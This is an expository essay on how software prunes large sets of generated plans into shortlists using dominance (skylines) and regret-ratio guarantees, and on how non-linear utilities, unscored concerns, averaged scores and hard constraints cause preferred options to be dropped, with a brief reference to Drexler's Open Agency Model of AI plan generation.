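# Preferred options lost to unmodeled attributes and non-linear human utilities

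## How a shortlist of plans is drawn up and what it guarantees

Software that helps people plan a journey, a building or a budget can usually produce far more options than anyone has time to read. Such software commonly scores each option on a few numerical attributes, discards most of the options based on these scores, and shows the person the rest. Research on databases and on multi-criteria decisions (choices that involve several goals at once) provides two guarantees for this kind of shortlist. The first is that for every discarded option, some option on the shortlist scores at least as well on every attribute. The second is that anyone who chooses from the shortlist loses at most a small share of the value they could have had. Both guarantees are theorems that rest on assumptions about what people want. When those assumptions fail, the software can discard the option a person would have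 chosen.

Choosing from a machine-made list is also part of one proposal for using very capable AI safely. In *The Open Agency Model*, Eric Drexler argues against building a single AI agent that makes its own plans and carries them out. Instead, generative models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, would propose many different plans. Other AI systems would act as critics and help select among the proposals, and still others would carry out the chosen plan in limited steps, with budgets and monitoring. Drexler gives travel planning as an everyday example and notes that "in routine operation, most outputs are discarded". His later essay *Framework for a Hypercapable World* leaves the choice among plans to humans, with AI advisers who point out problems and explain trade-offs. Neither text gives a rule for narrowing thousands of proposals to a few. Scoring is an obvious candidate,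 and if the critics use it, the person can choose only from the plans that score well enough to make the shortlist.

### Scores, utilities and the skyline

A *plan* is any option that the system has generated and a person could choose. A *scored attribute* is a property of plans that the system measures as a number and uses to select the *shortlist*, the small set of plans that the person sees. Higher scores are better, so the system has to score a cost in reverse, for instance as savings. *Pruning* means removing plans before the person sees them. An *unscored concern* is anything that matters to the person but has no score.

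A *utility function* represents what a person wants by giving each plan a number, with higher numbers for plans the person prefers. Most people could not write down their own utility function, so researchers assume only that it belongs to some class. A *linear utility* is a weighted sum of the scored attributes, with no negative weights. A *monotone utility* never falls when one scored attribute rises and the others stay the same. Every linear utility is monotone, but many monotone utilities are not linear, and this difference causes much of the trouble with shortlists.

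*Regret-Minimizing Representative Databases* (Nanongkai, Das Sarma and colleagues, 2010) introduced the regret ratio using a car dealer's database, which is the standard teaching example. Alice, a buyer, wants both fuel economy and power. The dealer does not know her utility, which is 0.2 times miles per gallon plus 0.8 times horsepower.

| Car | Miles per gallon | Horsepower | Alice's utility |
|---|---|---|---|
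| Toyota Prius | 51 | 134 | 117.4 |
| Honda Civic Hybrid | 40 | 110 | 96.0 |
| Ford Fusion | 41 | 191 | 161.0 |
| Nissan Altima Hybrid | 35 | 198 | 165.4 |
| Volkswagen Jetta TDI | 30 | 140 | 118.0 |

If Alice could state her weights, the dealer could just rank the cars for her, but often she can't. A slight change in the weights can also produce a totally different list, as Cuzzucoli (2022) warns in *Giving the Right Answer*, a short overview of the alternatives.

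Checking for dominance requires no weights. One plan *dominates* another when it is at least as good on every scored attribute and better on at least one. The Fusion dominates the Civic on both attributes, and it also dominates the Jetta. The *skyline*, or Pareto set, is the set of plans that no other plan dominates. Here it consists of the Prius, the Fusion and the Altima. Dominance pruning shows only the skyline, so it removes the Civic and the Jetta even though a buyer may want one of them for a reason the table doesn't record.

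The *dominance guarantee* is that, for every monotone utility over the scored attributes, the skyline contains a plan at least as good as any plan that pruning removed. Every removed plan is dominated by another plan. If that plan is also dominated, we can move to the plan that dominates it, and repeat. Because the list is finite and each move raises at least one score without lowering any, we eventually reach a skyline plan that scores at least as high as the removed plan on every attribute. Its utility must therefore be at least as high too. The two utilities can be equal, so a removed plan may have been a joint favourite, but the person loses no utility by choosing from the skyline.

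Under the guarantee, a dominated option can still beat some options on the skyline. Alice would take the dominated Jetta (118.0) over the Prius (117.4), which is on the skyline. Dropping the Jetta does her no harm only because the Fusion and the Altima are kept.

The skyline is the smallest set sure to contain everyone's top choice when any monotone utility is possible, as Asudeh, Nazi and colleagues (2018) point out in *RRR*, so cutting it further is safe only with a stronger assumption about preferences. But the skyline can be very large. Agarwal, Kumar and colleagues (2017) note in *Efficient Algorithms for k-Regret Minimizing Sets* that every option in a database can be on the skyline even with two attributes, and that the problem worsens as attributes are added, because a plan then has more ways to be better than its rivals at something. With ten thousand plans and six scores, dominance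 pruning may leave thousands.

### The regret ratio

Nanongkai and colleagues gave up on showing everyone their favourite and asked how much a person would lose without it. The *regret ratio* of a shortlist is the share of the best available utility that a person loses by choosing from the shortlist instead of from all plans:

regret ratio = 1 − (best utility on the shortlist) ÷ (best utility among all plans)

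Suppose the dealer shows Alice only the Prius and the Civic. She takes the Prius, which is worth 117.4 to her, but the Altima would have been worth 165.4. She loses 48, or 29% of the value she could have had. If the dealer had shown the Fusion instead of the Civic, she would have lost less than 3%.

The dealer does not know who will walk in, so the aim is to limit the *maximum regret ratio*, the largest regret ratio over every utility function in an assumed class. For the Prius and the Civic, it is 32% over all linear utilities. The worst case is a customer who cares only about horsepower and gets 134 instead of 198. The *regret guarantee* is that if a shortlist has a maximum regret ratio of ε over linear utilities, every person with a linear utility can get at least 1 − ε of their best available utility from it, though their favourite may well be missing.

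A small regret ratio can still allow a large drop in rank. Asudeh and colleagues give the example of wine ratings, which nominally run to 100, but the median bottle in a shop rates about 88. If the best wine on offer rates 90, a regret ratio of about 3% allows a wine rated 87, which is worse than most of the bottles in the shop.

The ratio also depends on where zero lies. Nanongkai and colleagues prove that multiplying an attribute by a constant, say to convert miles per gallon into kilometres per litre, does not change the ratio. Subtracting a constant can change it. Liao, Lall and colleagues (2025), in *High-dimensional Regret Minimization*, take the common step of rescaling each attribute so that its lowest value in the data becomes 0 and its highest becomes 1. If we rescale the five cars this way and adjust the weights so that Alice ranks every car exactly as before and by the same margins,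 her loss from the same two-car shortlist rises from 29% to 67%. She still gives up 48 points of utility, but the total they are divided by is smaller. With some choices of zero the ratio is meaningless, which is why *GRMR* (2020), a paper on a version of the problem that also allows negative weights, requires the top-ranked option to have a positive score. A figure such as "at most 10% regret" is therefore hard to interpret unless the scale is also given.

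### How the Cube algorithm picks a shortlist

In 2010, Nanongkai and colleagues used an algorithm they called Cube to prove that a small shortlist of k plans, each scored on d attributes, can keep the maximum regret ratio low for every linear utility at once.

1. For each attribute except the last, find the plan with the top score and put it on the shortlist. This uses up to d − 1 places.
2. Let t be the whole part of (k − d + 1)^(1/(d − 1)).
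3. On each of those d − 1 attributes, cut the range from zero to the top score into t equal intervals. The intervals sort the plans into t^(d − 1) buckets, and plans in the same bucket have similar scores on everything but the last attribute.
4. From each bucket that holds any plans, add the one that scores highest on the last attribute.

With the five cars and room for three, t is 2. Cube first takes the Prius for its fuel economy. It then cuts the range from 0 to 51 miles per gallon in half. All five cars fall in the upper half, so it takes the most powerful, the Altima. The customer who loses most from this pair weights fuel economy at 0.8 and horsepower at 0.2. That customer values the Prius and the Altima at 67.6 each and the omitted Fusion at 71, a loss of just under 5%, while the theorem allows up to 33%.

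By that theorem, the maximum regret ratio of Cube's shortlist is at most (d − 1)/(t + d − 1). Suppose a person's favourite plan p is not on the list. The list still holds a plan s from the same bucket. Cube picked s for its score on the last attribute, so it scores at least as high as p there. On each other attribute, s falls short of p by at most one interval, which is the top score divided by t. Let M be the largest product of the top score on one of these other attributes and the person's weight on it. The loss from taking s instead of p is then at most (d − 1) × M/t. For each of those attributes, the list also holds the plan with the top score, so the person can get a utility of at least M from the list. The loss is thus at most (d − 1)/t times the best utility on the list, and dividing the loss by the sum of the loss and that utility gives the bound.

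The argument relies on the weighted sum in two places. It assumes that small shortfalls on separate attributes add up to a small total loss, and that a top score on one attribute counts in full however badly the plan does on the others. The second assumption fails for someone who has no use for a very slow plan, however much it saves.

The bound does not depend on the number of plans in the database. For two attributes and ten plans shown, t is 9 and the bound is 1/10, so nobody with a linear utility loses more than 10%, whether the system generated a hundred plans or a billion. The bound weakens quickly as attributes are added. For six attributes and twenty plans shown, t is the fifth root of 15 rounded down, which is 1, and the bound is 5/6, or 83%. With t equal to 1 there is a single bucket, so Cube does little more than pick the best plan on each attribute. The bound does not improve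 until the shortlist reaches 37 plans, when it drops to 71%. Getting it to 10% would take a shortlist of more than 184 million plans.

With six attributes, Cube needs a list roughly 100,000 times as long to cut the guaranteed regret tenfold. The later method of Agarwal and colleagues needs one about 316 times as long, and they show that this rate of growth is the best possible in the worst case. *An experimental survey of regret minimization query and variants* (Xie, Wong and Lall, 2019) reports a lower bound that applies to every algorithm. For six attributes and a shortlist of twenty plans, the bound is just under 3%, so on some databases any such shortlist leaves somebody with at least that much regret. The survey also reports that finding the best possible shortlist is NP-hard with three or more attributes, meaning that no efficient exact method is known.

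Results in experiments look much better than the worst case. Nanongkai and colleagues also tested a rule called Greedy, which starts with the plan that scores highest on one attribute, then repeatedly adds the plan whose absence currently causes the most regret. Greedy has no guarantee comparable to Cube's. On synthetic databases of 10,000 options with six attributes, twenty options chosen by Greedy kept the maximum regret ratio at or below 16%, compared with the theorem's 83% limit for Cube. With ten options, the ratio was closer to 25% on the harder data, where a high score on one attribute tends to go with low scores on others. On three of four real datasets, the best method needed only ten options to keep the ratio under 1%. On the fourth, which had nine attributes, the ratio was almost 17%. Cube did less well, and Xie and colleagues later also found that it is fast but its shortlists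 leave large regret.

These experiments show how loose the bound is, but they cannot show whether people have linear utilities, because no people took part. The researchers assumed linearity by computing each shortlist's maximum regret over linear utilities only.

Liao and colleagues, who work on databases with a hundred or more attributes, describe an algorithm named Sphere as the state of the art for choosing a shortlist in a single step. Its bound is of the best possible order, but the shortlist must have at least as many places as there are attributes. Some such condition is unavoidable. Suppose each of three plans scores 100 on a different attribute and close to zero on the other two. A shortlist of two then leaves almost nothing for someone who cares only about the missing plan's strong attribute. The method Liao and colleagues propose has the person compare a few options at a time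 and infers the weights from the answers, in fewer than 30 rounds under its default settings. It also assumes that utility is linear and that at most five attributes matter to the person.

Cuzzucoli reports that linearity is defended on the grounds that weighted sums are simple and describe most users well enough. Both guarantees also assume that the user's preferences depend only on the scored attributes. This assumption gets less attention, perhaps because it looks like a matter of notation. Xie and colleagues stipulate that the user picks the attributes of interest and decides on those alone, and Asudeh and colleagues set aside, in a footnote, any attribute that plays no part in the user's preferences. If a utility depends on an unscored concern, it is not a function of the scores, so neither theorem applies.

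### A plan that no weighted sum ranks first

The two guarantees protect different plans even when the scores cover everything that matters. An example with four plans, each scored out of 100 for speed and for savings, shows this.

| Plan | Speed | Savings | Utility at equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 10 | 55 |
| B | 60 | 45 | 52.5 |
| C | 10 | 100 | 55 |
| D | 55 | 40 | 47.5 |

B dominates D, so dominance pruning removes D and keeps the other three. Now suppose there is room for only two, and the system looks for the pair with the lowest maximum regret ratio over linear utilities. Let w be the weight on speed and 1 − w the weight on savings. The three plans are then worth:

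- A: 10 + 90w
- B: 45 + 15w
- C: 100 − 90w

A is at least as good as B whenever w is 7/15 (about 0.47) or more, and C is at least as good as B whenever w is 11/21 (about 0.52) or less. Those ranges overlap, so one of the two beats B at every weighting. B comes closest at equal weights, where it is 2.5 points behind. The shortlist of A and C therefore has zero regret for every linear utility, and a system that minimises regret can be expected to choose it. Replacing C with B looks like a mistake by this measure. The maximum regret ratio would be 55%, because someone who cares only about savings would get 45 instead of 100.

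A skyline plan that is best for at least one linear utility is a *supported plan*. A and C are supported and B is *unsupported*. Nanongkai and colleagues call any option that no linear utility ranks strictly first a "junk point", and they see a merit in the regret ratio never changing when junk points are added or deleted. This prevents a car company from pushing its main products onto the list by filling the database with cars nobody wants, which was their concern. But the junk-point definition also puts B in the same class as D, although no plan dominates B and a person who wants both reasonable speed and reasonable savings would readily pick it.

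Running the two kinds of pruning in sequence, as Nanongkai and colleagues did in their timing tests, makes matters slightly worse. The first drops D because B is better, and the second then drops B, so the person sees neither. Someone with balanced tastes might have preferred even D to either A or C.

Nanongkai and colleagues call their techniques "very specific to linear utility functions" and name several other classes of utility function that deserve their own bounds. Later researchers supplied some of these. The paper ends by hoping for a bound on the regret ratio for all monotone functions, which would have to cover the people who would choose B.

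## Preferences that no weighted sum of the scores can express

Suppose a traveller cares only about speed and savings, and always wants more of both. Every concern then has a score, and the traveller's utility is monotone. But if the traveller's favourite is plan B from the last example (60 for speed and 45 for savings), a system that assumes linear utilities still drops it and shows only A (100 and 10) and C (10 and 100).

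### Why weights cannot reach some plans

Each plan can be plotted as a point on a chart, with speed on the horizontal axis and savings on the vertical axis. A linear utility gives the same value to every point on a straight line that slopes down to the right, and the weights determine how steep the line is. The best plan for given weights is the first one the line meets as it moves from beyond all the plans towards the origin, keeping the same slope. The straight segment from A to C passes through (60, 50), five points above B, so B sits in a dent in the outer edge of the plans and the line always meets A or C first, whatever the weights.

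The supported plans are those the line can meet first. Each is either a corner of the outer edge or a point on a straight stretch between corners. *Folklore in Multi-Objective Optimisation* (2026) proves that a plan is a corner exactly when it is the only best plan for some weights. A plan at (55, 55) would lie halfway between A and C and tie with both at equal weights, but it would never be the only best plan. A system that minimises regret over linear utilities gains nothing by keeping it, even though many people would prefer it to either neighbour.

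Allowing weights of zero can change which plans count as supported. Suppose all the plans tie on a third attribute, safety. A utility that counts only safety then ranks every plan joint best, so B would count as supported. Könen and Stiglmayr (2025), in *On Supportedness in Multi-Objective Combinatorial Optimization*, found that the literature uses several definitions that disagree in such cases. They call a plan supported only if it is best for some set of weights that are all above zero, and "weakly supported" if it is best only when at least one weight is zero. With two attributes, the two definitions pick out the same plans.

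Dents appear because many plans can't be mixed. Nobody can take half of one train route and half of another. But someone dividing money between two funds can put half in each, so the points between the two funds are also available. For cases like this, Könen and Stiglmayr cite a 1974 theorem by Isermann that every skyline plan in a linear programme is best for some positive weights. In a linear programme, the choices vary continuously and the scores and limits are linear.

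### What people lose when B is missing

The loss depends on how the person combines the two scores.

| Utility | A | B | C | Loss from seeing only A and C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the scores | 55 | 52.5 | 55 | 0% |
| CES utility with b = 0.5 | 43.3 | 52.2 | 43.3 | 17% |
| Square root of the product | 31.6 | 52.0 | 31.6 | 39% |
| Weaker of the two scores | 10 | 45 | 10 | 78% |

The maximum regret ratio over linear utilities is zero for this shortlist, so a system that reports that figure would not reveal the other three losses.

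CES stands for constant elasticity of substitution, a family of utilities from economics. To compute one, raise each score to the power b, take a weighted sum, and raise the result to the power 1/b. When b is 1, the utility is linear. As b approaches 0, it approaches a weighted product, and as b falls toward negative infinity, it approaches the lower score. A little curvature is enough to change the choice. With equal weights and b = 0.85, B is worth 52.4 and A is worth 51.7.

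Some people with non-linear utilities lose nothing, though, because they never value a blend of two plans above the better of the two (economists call such a utility quasi-convex). The blend of A and C at (60, 50) beats B on both attributes, so B is worth no more to these people than the blend, and the blend is worth no more than the better of A and C. The same argument works for any unsupported plan, because some blend of supported plans scores higher on every attribute. So only people with some taste for balance can lose when a system drops the unsupported plans. That taste is common enough for economists to build it into their standard utility functions.

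### How common unsupported plans are

In discrete problems such as choosing routes, assigning workers to jobs or packing a limited space, unsupported plans typically outnumber supported ones, according to Könen and Stiglmayr. *A simple and efficient dichotomic search algorithm* (2019) says only that the majority "may be" unsupported. Neither source gives a percentage, and no single figure would fit every problem, because the share depends on how strongly the scores conflict. *Analyzing the Effect of Objective Correlation on the Efficient Set of MNK-Landscapes* (2012) measured the share of supported plans on artificial problems with an adjustable correlation between the scores. At a correlation of 0.9, nearly all the skyline plans were supported, and the supported share fell as the correlation fell. Unsupported plans are thus most common where the scores conflict most, which is also where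 people face the hardest choices.

Weighted sums can miss most of the good options in Deep Sea Treasure, a standard test problem in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error to collect reward. A submarine can reach any of ten treasures, and the richer ones take longer to reach. The original treasure values, listed in *Latent-Conditioned Policy Gradient for Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023), rise from 1 to 124, slowly at first and then steeply. *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL* (2025) reports 11 runs of a learner on a version whose trade-off curve has dents, each run with a different weighting of treasure against time. Together, the runs found only the two solutions at the extremes. Another learner, which compared options by dominance instead of adding up their scores, missed only one solution. This problem is an extreme case, and researchers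 also use a version without dents, in which weighted sums can in principle find every treasure.

The number of unsupported plans also doesn't measure how much it matters to miss them. If a supported plan scores almost the same as the missing one, few people will mind. *Supported nondominated points as a representation of the nondominated set* (Sayın, 2024) found that in packing and assignment problems, the supported plans almost always represent the whole nondominated set well, even though they are a minority of it.

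Könen and Stiglmayr (2026), in *Supportedness in Multi-Objective Minimum Cost Flow Problem*, report a less reassuring result for networks that carry goods or power. One of their measures, the hypervolume ratio, takes the region of score combinations that some plan in a subset matches or beats, and divides its size by that of the corresponding region for the whole skyline. For A and C, measured from zero, the ratio is only 52%, so a deep dent does lower it. In their networks, the ratio stayed close to 100% for the set of all supported plans, but fell much lower for the corner plans alone as the capacity of the links grew. Corner plans are the only ones worth keeping in a regret-minimising system, and the full supported set can be far too long to show to anyone.

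Software can also lose B before any pruning. If it finds plans by maximising one weighted sum after another, it never generates B. Network routing researchers call the regions this search skips "duality gaps". *An interactive bi-objective shortest path approach*, from the late 1990s, proposes a separate search inside them.

### Regret bounds for curved utilities

Nanongkai and colleagues had asked for regret bounds beyond linear utilities. Kessler Faulkner, Brackenbury and Lall (2015), in *k-Regret Queries with Nonlinear Utilities*, responded with three algorithms that build on Cube. According to *K-Regret Queries Using Multiplicative Utility Functions* (Qi, Zuo and colleagues, 2018), these algorithms handle three classes of utility. In the first two, the utility is still a sum, but a curve transforms each score before it is added. The curves flatten as the score rises in the "concave" class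 and steepen in the "convex" class. The third class is CES.

For CES utilities with b between 0 and 1, the 2015 regret bound for k plans and d attributes shrinks slowly, in proportion to 1/(b × k^(b/(d − 1))). With six attributes and b = 0.5, cutting the bound tenfold requires a shortlist about ten billion times as long, compared with roughly 100,000 times as long for Cube and linear utilities.

A weighted sum adds the same value for every extra unit, however much the person already has. But an extra 4 gigabytes of memory greatly improves an old computer with half a gigabyte and makes no noticeable difference to a server with 256. To describe these diminishing returns better, Qi and colleagues use *multiplicative utilities*, which raise each score to its own exponent and multiply the results. The exponents are not negative and add up to at most 1.

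Their worked example is less convincing than the memory case. It has six computers with clock speeds between 1.7 and 3.0 and brand-recognition scores between 50 and 90. A sum with equal weights ranks the slowest computer first because it has the highest brand score, while the square root of the product ranks first one that does well on both. But a weighted sum also ranks that balanced computer first if clock speed gets thirty times the weight of brand recognition, so the problem with the equal-weight sum comes from the units.

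The MinVar algorithm works like Cube, with two changes. First, it divides each attribute into t intervals that hold about the same number of plans, whereas Cube makes the intervals equally wide. No MinVar interval may be wider than Cube's. Second, if the shortlist still has room at the end, MinVar raises t by one and repeats. The even split helps when many plans have similar attribute values, because Cube may put most of them into one bucket and keep only one, while MinVar splits them among several buckets.

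If all scores lie between 1 and 2, the maximum regret ratio of MinVar's shortlist over multiplicative utilities is at most ln(1 + 1/t). The proof, like the one for Cube, compares the person's favourite plan p with s, the plan kept from the same bucket. On the last attribute, s scores at least as high as p, and on every other attribute it scores at most 1/t lower. Since s scores at least 1 on each attribute, p's score is at most 1 + 1/t times that of s. Taking logarithms turns the product into a weighted sum, and because the exponents add up to at most 1, the logarithms of the two utilities differ by at most ln(1 + 1/t). The share of utility lost is at most this difference. With two attributes, the bound is 41% for three plans and about 5% for twenty.

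Much of this comes from the assumption that scores lie between 1 and 2. Every utility then also lies between 1 and 2, so a shortlist of one randomly chosen plan already keeps everyone's regret below 50%. For six attributes and twenty plans, t is 1 and the theorem's bound on regret is 69%, which is weaker than the random plan's guarantee.

To get scores into this range, Qi and colleagues divide each score by the top score and add 1. Adding a constant changes the regret ratio but not the person's ranking when utilities are linear, whereas it can change the ranking when they are products. Someone who values plans by the square root of the product prefers D, at (55, 40), to A by 46.9 to 31.6. On the rescaled scores, the same formula puts A slightly ahead, and the loss from seeing only A and C drops from 39% to under 3%. On the original scores, which run from 10 to 100, the general version of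 the bound is 170% for three plans. Qi and colleagues acknowledge that the bound can exceed 100%, at which point it guarantees nothing. MinVar also fails on this example, picking A and C when it has room for two plans.

They report that maximum regret ratios were consistently small in their experiments, where the utilities again came from the classes they had assumed.

They also offer a tighter bound for CES utilities with b between 0 and 1, d^(1/b)/(t + d^(1/b)), but it is wrong. The proof replaces a score with the top score in a term with a negative exponent, which makes the term smaller where an upper limit is needed. For two attributes, ten plans and b = 0.5, the formula limits the loss to 31%. Suppose one bucket contains a plan that scores 0.01 for speed and 100 for savings, and another that scores 11 and 99. MinVar keeps the plan with 100. If the other nine plans on the shortlist offer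 speed and almost no savings, a person who weights both scores equally loses 42%. Correcting the proof raises the limit to 44% for this case and gives the same rate of improvement as the slower 2015 bound.

### Why no bound covers every monotone utility

No regret bound below 100% can hold for all monotone utilities unless the shortlist contains the whole skyline.

Suppose a shortlist leaves out a skyline plan p and contains no plan with exactly the same scores as p. Suppose also that a person's utility is 1 for every plan that scores at least as high as p on every attribute, and 0 for every other plan. This utility is monotone, since raising a score can only move a plan from 0 to 1. The best available utility is 1, because p has it. To have utility 1, a plan on the shortlist would need either to have the same scores as p, which we have ruled out, or to dominate p, which is impossible because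 p is on the skyline. So every plan on the shortlist has utility 0 for this person, and the regret ratio is 100%.

For B, this utility describes a traveller who needs at least 60 for speed and at least 45 for savings and has no use for anything less. Smoother preferences than this hard constraint lead to the same result. The person who judges plans by their weaker score loses 78% with A and C. If we square this person's utility, every plan keeps its rank and the person makes the same choices, but the loss becomes 95%. Higher powers bring it as close to 100% as we like. The class of monotone utilities includes all these powers, so if a shortlist causes any loss for someone in the class, the maximum regret ratio over the class is 100%. This does not happen with linear utilities, because the square of a weighted sum is generally not a weighted sum.

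Requiring diminishing returns rules out such powers, but the guarantee still fails. For example, three plans might score (100, 0.01), (1, 1) and (0.01, 100), and someone might value each plan by its weaker score. This utility is concave, meaning that a blend of two plans is worth at least the corresponding average of their utilities. If the shortlist omits the middle plan, that person loses 99% of the utility they could have had. With a longer row of plans, each a hundred times better than the last on one score and a hundred times worse on the other, the guarantee fails for any shortlist with fewer places than there are plans.

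To protect every monotone utility, a system therefore has to show the whole skyline, which is sometimes small enough to show in full. *Smoothed Analysis of Pareto Curves in Multiobjective Optimization* (2020) cites a study of the German railway timetable that compared connections on travel time, fare and number of changes, and found at most eight skyline connections between any two stations. The skylines may be this small because the scores are correlated. For example, slow connections often have many changes too.

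### When the scores are averages

A system often has to predict a plan's scores before anyone carries it out, and it may report the average over the possible outcomes. Dominance pruning can then remove a plan that the person would prefer, even if their utility is monotone and the system shows the full skyline.

Suppose plan X is certain to score 58 for speed and 44 for savings. Plan Y is certain to score 45 for savings, but its speed score is either 20 or 100, with even odds. Y averages 60 for speed and 45 for savings, so it dominates X and the system drops X. Someone whose utility is the lower of the two scores gets 44 from X. From Y they get 20 if the plan turns out slow and 45 if it turns out fast, which averages 32.5. The dominance guarantee fails because this person's utility depends on the actual scores, and the system compared only their averages.

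Researchers in multi-objective reinforcement learning distinguish two goals that match the two ways of valuing Y. A *policy* is a rule for how to act, and its *return* is the total it collects on each objective in one run. The *utility of expected returns* averages the returns over many runs and then applies the utility function, which makes Y worth 45, more than X. The *expected utility of returns* (ESR) applies the utility function to each run and then averages the results, which makes Y worth 32.5. The two always agree for a linear utility, because the average of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the averages.

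The choice also determines how to interpret a result that seems to support weighted sums. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024) shows that maximising weighted sums can reach every Pareto-optimal policy if policies may act at random, but can miss some if policies must be deterministic. *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) keeps linear weights partly for a similar reason, since the achievable average returns form a convex set in a standard class of problems.

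Choosing between plans at random fills the dents. A lottery that picks A with probability 0.6 and C with probability 0.4 has average scores of 64 and 46, which beats B on both. But whichever plan is drawn, one of its scores is 10. Someone choosing how to commute over a whole year may care about the averages, so alternating between A and C could work well. For someone making a single journey, the lottery is worth 10 and B is worth 45.

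Some learners do optimise the expected utility of returns. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning Based on Decomposition* (2023) ran one, EUPG, with a non-linear utility on the dented version of Deep Sea Treasure, and it reached treasures in the dent. EUPG takes account of the reward it has collected so far in a run, which is necessary because a non-linear utility makes the value of the next reward depend on it. This is harder when outcomes are random. *Addressing the issue of stochastic environments and local decision-making* (2022) explains that a learner which applies the utility function using only its current state may fail to maximise utility over the whole run, and that one proposed fix works only in deterministic environments.

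A planner that stores only average scores lacks the information needed to compare X and Y. Removing X is safe for every monotone utility only if, for any set of minimum-score pairs, Y is at least as likely as X to meet at least one pair in the set. Y fails this condition because it reaches 58 and 44 only half the time, while X is certain to reach them.

### The case for weighted sums

The usual reply is that weighted sums describe people well enough in practice. The best-known evidence comes from the psychologist Robyn Dawes, who reported in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979) that even crude sums, with equal weights or random weights of the right sign, often predicted outcomes such as students' later grades better than expert judges did.

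A weighted sum can predict utility accurately across a whole population of plans and still produce a poor shortlist. If plans are spread evenly over all combinations of two scores from 0 to 100, the plain sum of the scores has a correlation of 0.95 with the square root of their product and 0.87 with the lower score. A weighted sum would therefore appear to fit people with either of these utilities well. Most of the agreement comes from pairs in which one plan is better on both scores, which all monotone utilities rank the same way. Dominance pruning leaves no such pairs. If the remaining plans all have scores that add up to 100, the plain sum can't distinguish between them, but the square root of the product still ranges from 0 to 50.

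*Use of Piecewise Linear Value Functions in Interactive Multicriteria Decision Support* (Stewart, 1993) comes closer to the shortlist problem. It used simulation to test methods that fit a value function to a person's preference judgements and use it to help choose from a fixed set of options. Stewart varied the modelling assumptions to see which made the best use of the judgements and were least affected by errors in them, and concluded that non-linearities in the value function need to be modelled. To model them, a method passes each score through a curve made of straight pieces, fitted to the person's judgements, before adding up the results. Methods that did this and also used judgements about trade-offs between pairs of attributes were highly robust to errors in the judgements.

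B can rank first if we apply a non-linear function to each score before adding. With square roots, for example, B gets 14.5, while A and C get 13.2 each.

Stewart's result does not contradict Dawes's, because Dawes compared predictions with real outcomes, where small errors on individual cases average out, while Stewart examined the quality of a choice among options. Stewart's simulation had no human participants, so it can show how much a linear model worsens choices when preferences are curved, but not how curved people's preferences are.

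## Hard limits, ideal levels and conditional preferences

Someone with €200 to spend can't take a €220 journey, however fast it is. The budget is a *hard constraint*, a condition that a plan must meet whatever its other merits. On the savings score, a limit on cost becomes a *floor*, or minimum score. People can also have *ceilings*, which are maximum scores, and *ideal levels*, which are scores that a plan gets worse by moving above or below.

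### Why a heavy weight is not a limit

Suppose a traveller needs at least 40 for speed and at least 40 for savings, and the system has the same four plans as before: A (100 for speed and 10 for savings), B (60 and 45), C (10 and 100) and D (55 and 40). Only B and D meet both floors. A system that uses weighted sums might represent the savings floor by giving savings a heavy weight. It then picks C, which clears the savings floor by 60 points but misses the speed floor by 30. If the weight shifts to speed, the system picks A, which misses the savings floor. A weight sets the rate at which one score trades for another, so it can't represent a minimum of 40.

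Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, describe the same problem in machine learning, where engineers often add a requirement to the training objective with a fixed weight. In their example, the task is to make cos x as small as possible for x between 0 and π/2 while keeping sin x at or below some limit between 0 and 1. The best x is where sin x equals the limit, but minimising cos x + c sin x never finds it, whatever the fixed weight c. If c is below 1, the minimum is at π/2, where sin x is 1 and exceeds the limit. If c is above 1, the minimum is at 0, where sin x is 0 and none of the allowed amount is used. The trade-off curve has a dent, like the one around B, so minimising a weighted sum reaches only the curve's ends.

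Even without dents, someone has to find the right weight by trial and error. Ramirez and colleagues report that it took seven full training runs to find a weight at which a neural network used only about half of its parameters, as required.

A *penalty* on the shortfall does contain the limit, because it lowers a plan's value for every point below the floor and subtracts nothing once the plan meets it. Ramirez and colleagues exempt this classical kind of penalty from their criticism. Suppose the traveller values each plan at the average of its scores, minus P for every point below a floor. A and C each lose 30P, so B ranks first as soon as P is more than 1/12. But if we add a fifth plan at (100, 39), which averages 69.5 and misses the savings floor by one point, P has to exceed 17 for B to rank first. A hard constraint rejects the new plan however fast it is. On any fixed list, some penalty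 is large enough to give the same choice as the constraint, but a system that sets the penalty before generating the plans has no way to calculate how large it must be.

Squaring the shortfall makes the penalty for near misses even smaller, since missing by a tenth of a point then adds only a hundredth of P. *Sample-wise Constrained Learning via a Sequential Penalty Approach* (2026) reports a result consistent with this, from a neural network that had to classify images of handwritten digits while keeping its error in reconstructing them within set limits. Squared penalties left many of the limits unmet, even with large starting weights. In all but one setting, at least one linear penalty gave both better accuracy and fewer unmet limits.

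### Floors, ceilings and ideal levels on the four plans

The shortlist of A and C has zero regret for every linear utility, and the skyline is A, B and C. Three travellers with different requirements fare as follows.

| What the traveller wants | Favourite | Shortlist of A and C | Skyline |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 40 on both scores | B | Favourite missing | Favourite kept |
| At least 40 on both scores, and at most 58 for speed | D | Favourite missing | Favourite missing |
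| Speed close to 55, with savings a lesser concern | D | Favourite missing | Favourite missing |

With only the two floors, neither A nor C is acceptable, but the skyline still includes B, which is. If any plan on a list is acceptable, the skyline contains an acceptable plan that is at least as good, because a plan that dominates another scores at least as high on every attribute and so meets every floor the other meets. The regret guarantee has no such protection, and the previous section showed that thresholds like these push the maximum regret ratio to 100%.

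A traveller who gets sick on fast trains might set a maximum of 58 for speed. Only D meets that limit, but dominance pruning has already removed it because B scores 5 points higher on both attributes. The traveller therefore can't take any of the three plans shown.

An ideal level is a less clear-cut case. Someone who has to meet a friend off another train might want a speed of exactly 55. D has that speed and B is off by 5, but B offers more savings, so the choice depends on how much punctuality matters. If each point away from 55 is as bad for the traveller as losing w points of savings, D is worth 40, B is worth 45 − 5w and C is worth 100 − 45w. The traveller prefers D when w is more than 4/3. If only a speed of 55 is acceptable, the traveller has a target, which is a floor and a ceiling at the same level.

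When a user sets a minimum on a scored attribute, the skyline still contains their preferred option, but a shortlist chosen for low regret over linear utilities may not. If the user instead has a maximum, a target or an ideal level, both the skyline and the shortlist can omit that option.

### Filtering before and after pruning

Suppose the system receives the floors and the ceiling only after it has computed the skyline. It then filters A, B and C, and nothing is left. If it had filtered all four plans before computing the skyline, it would have shown D.

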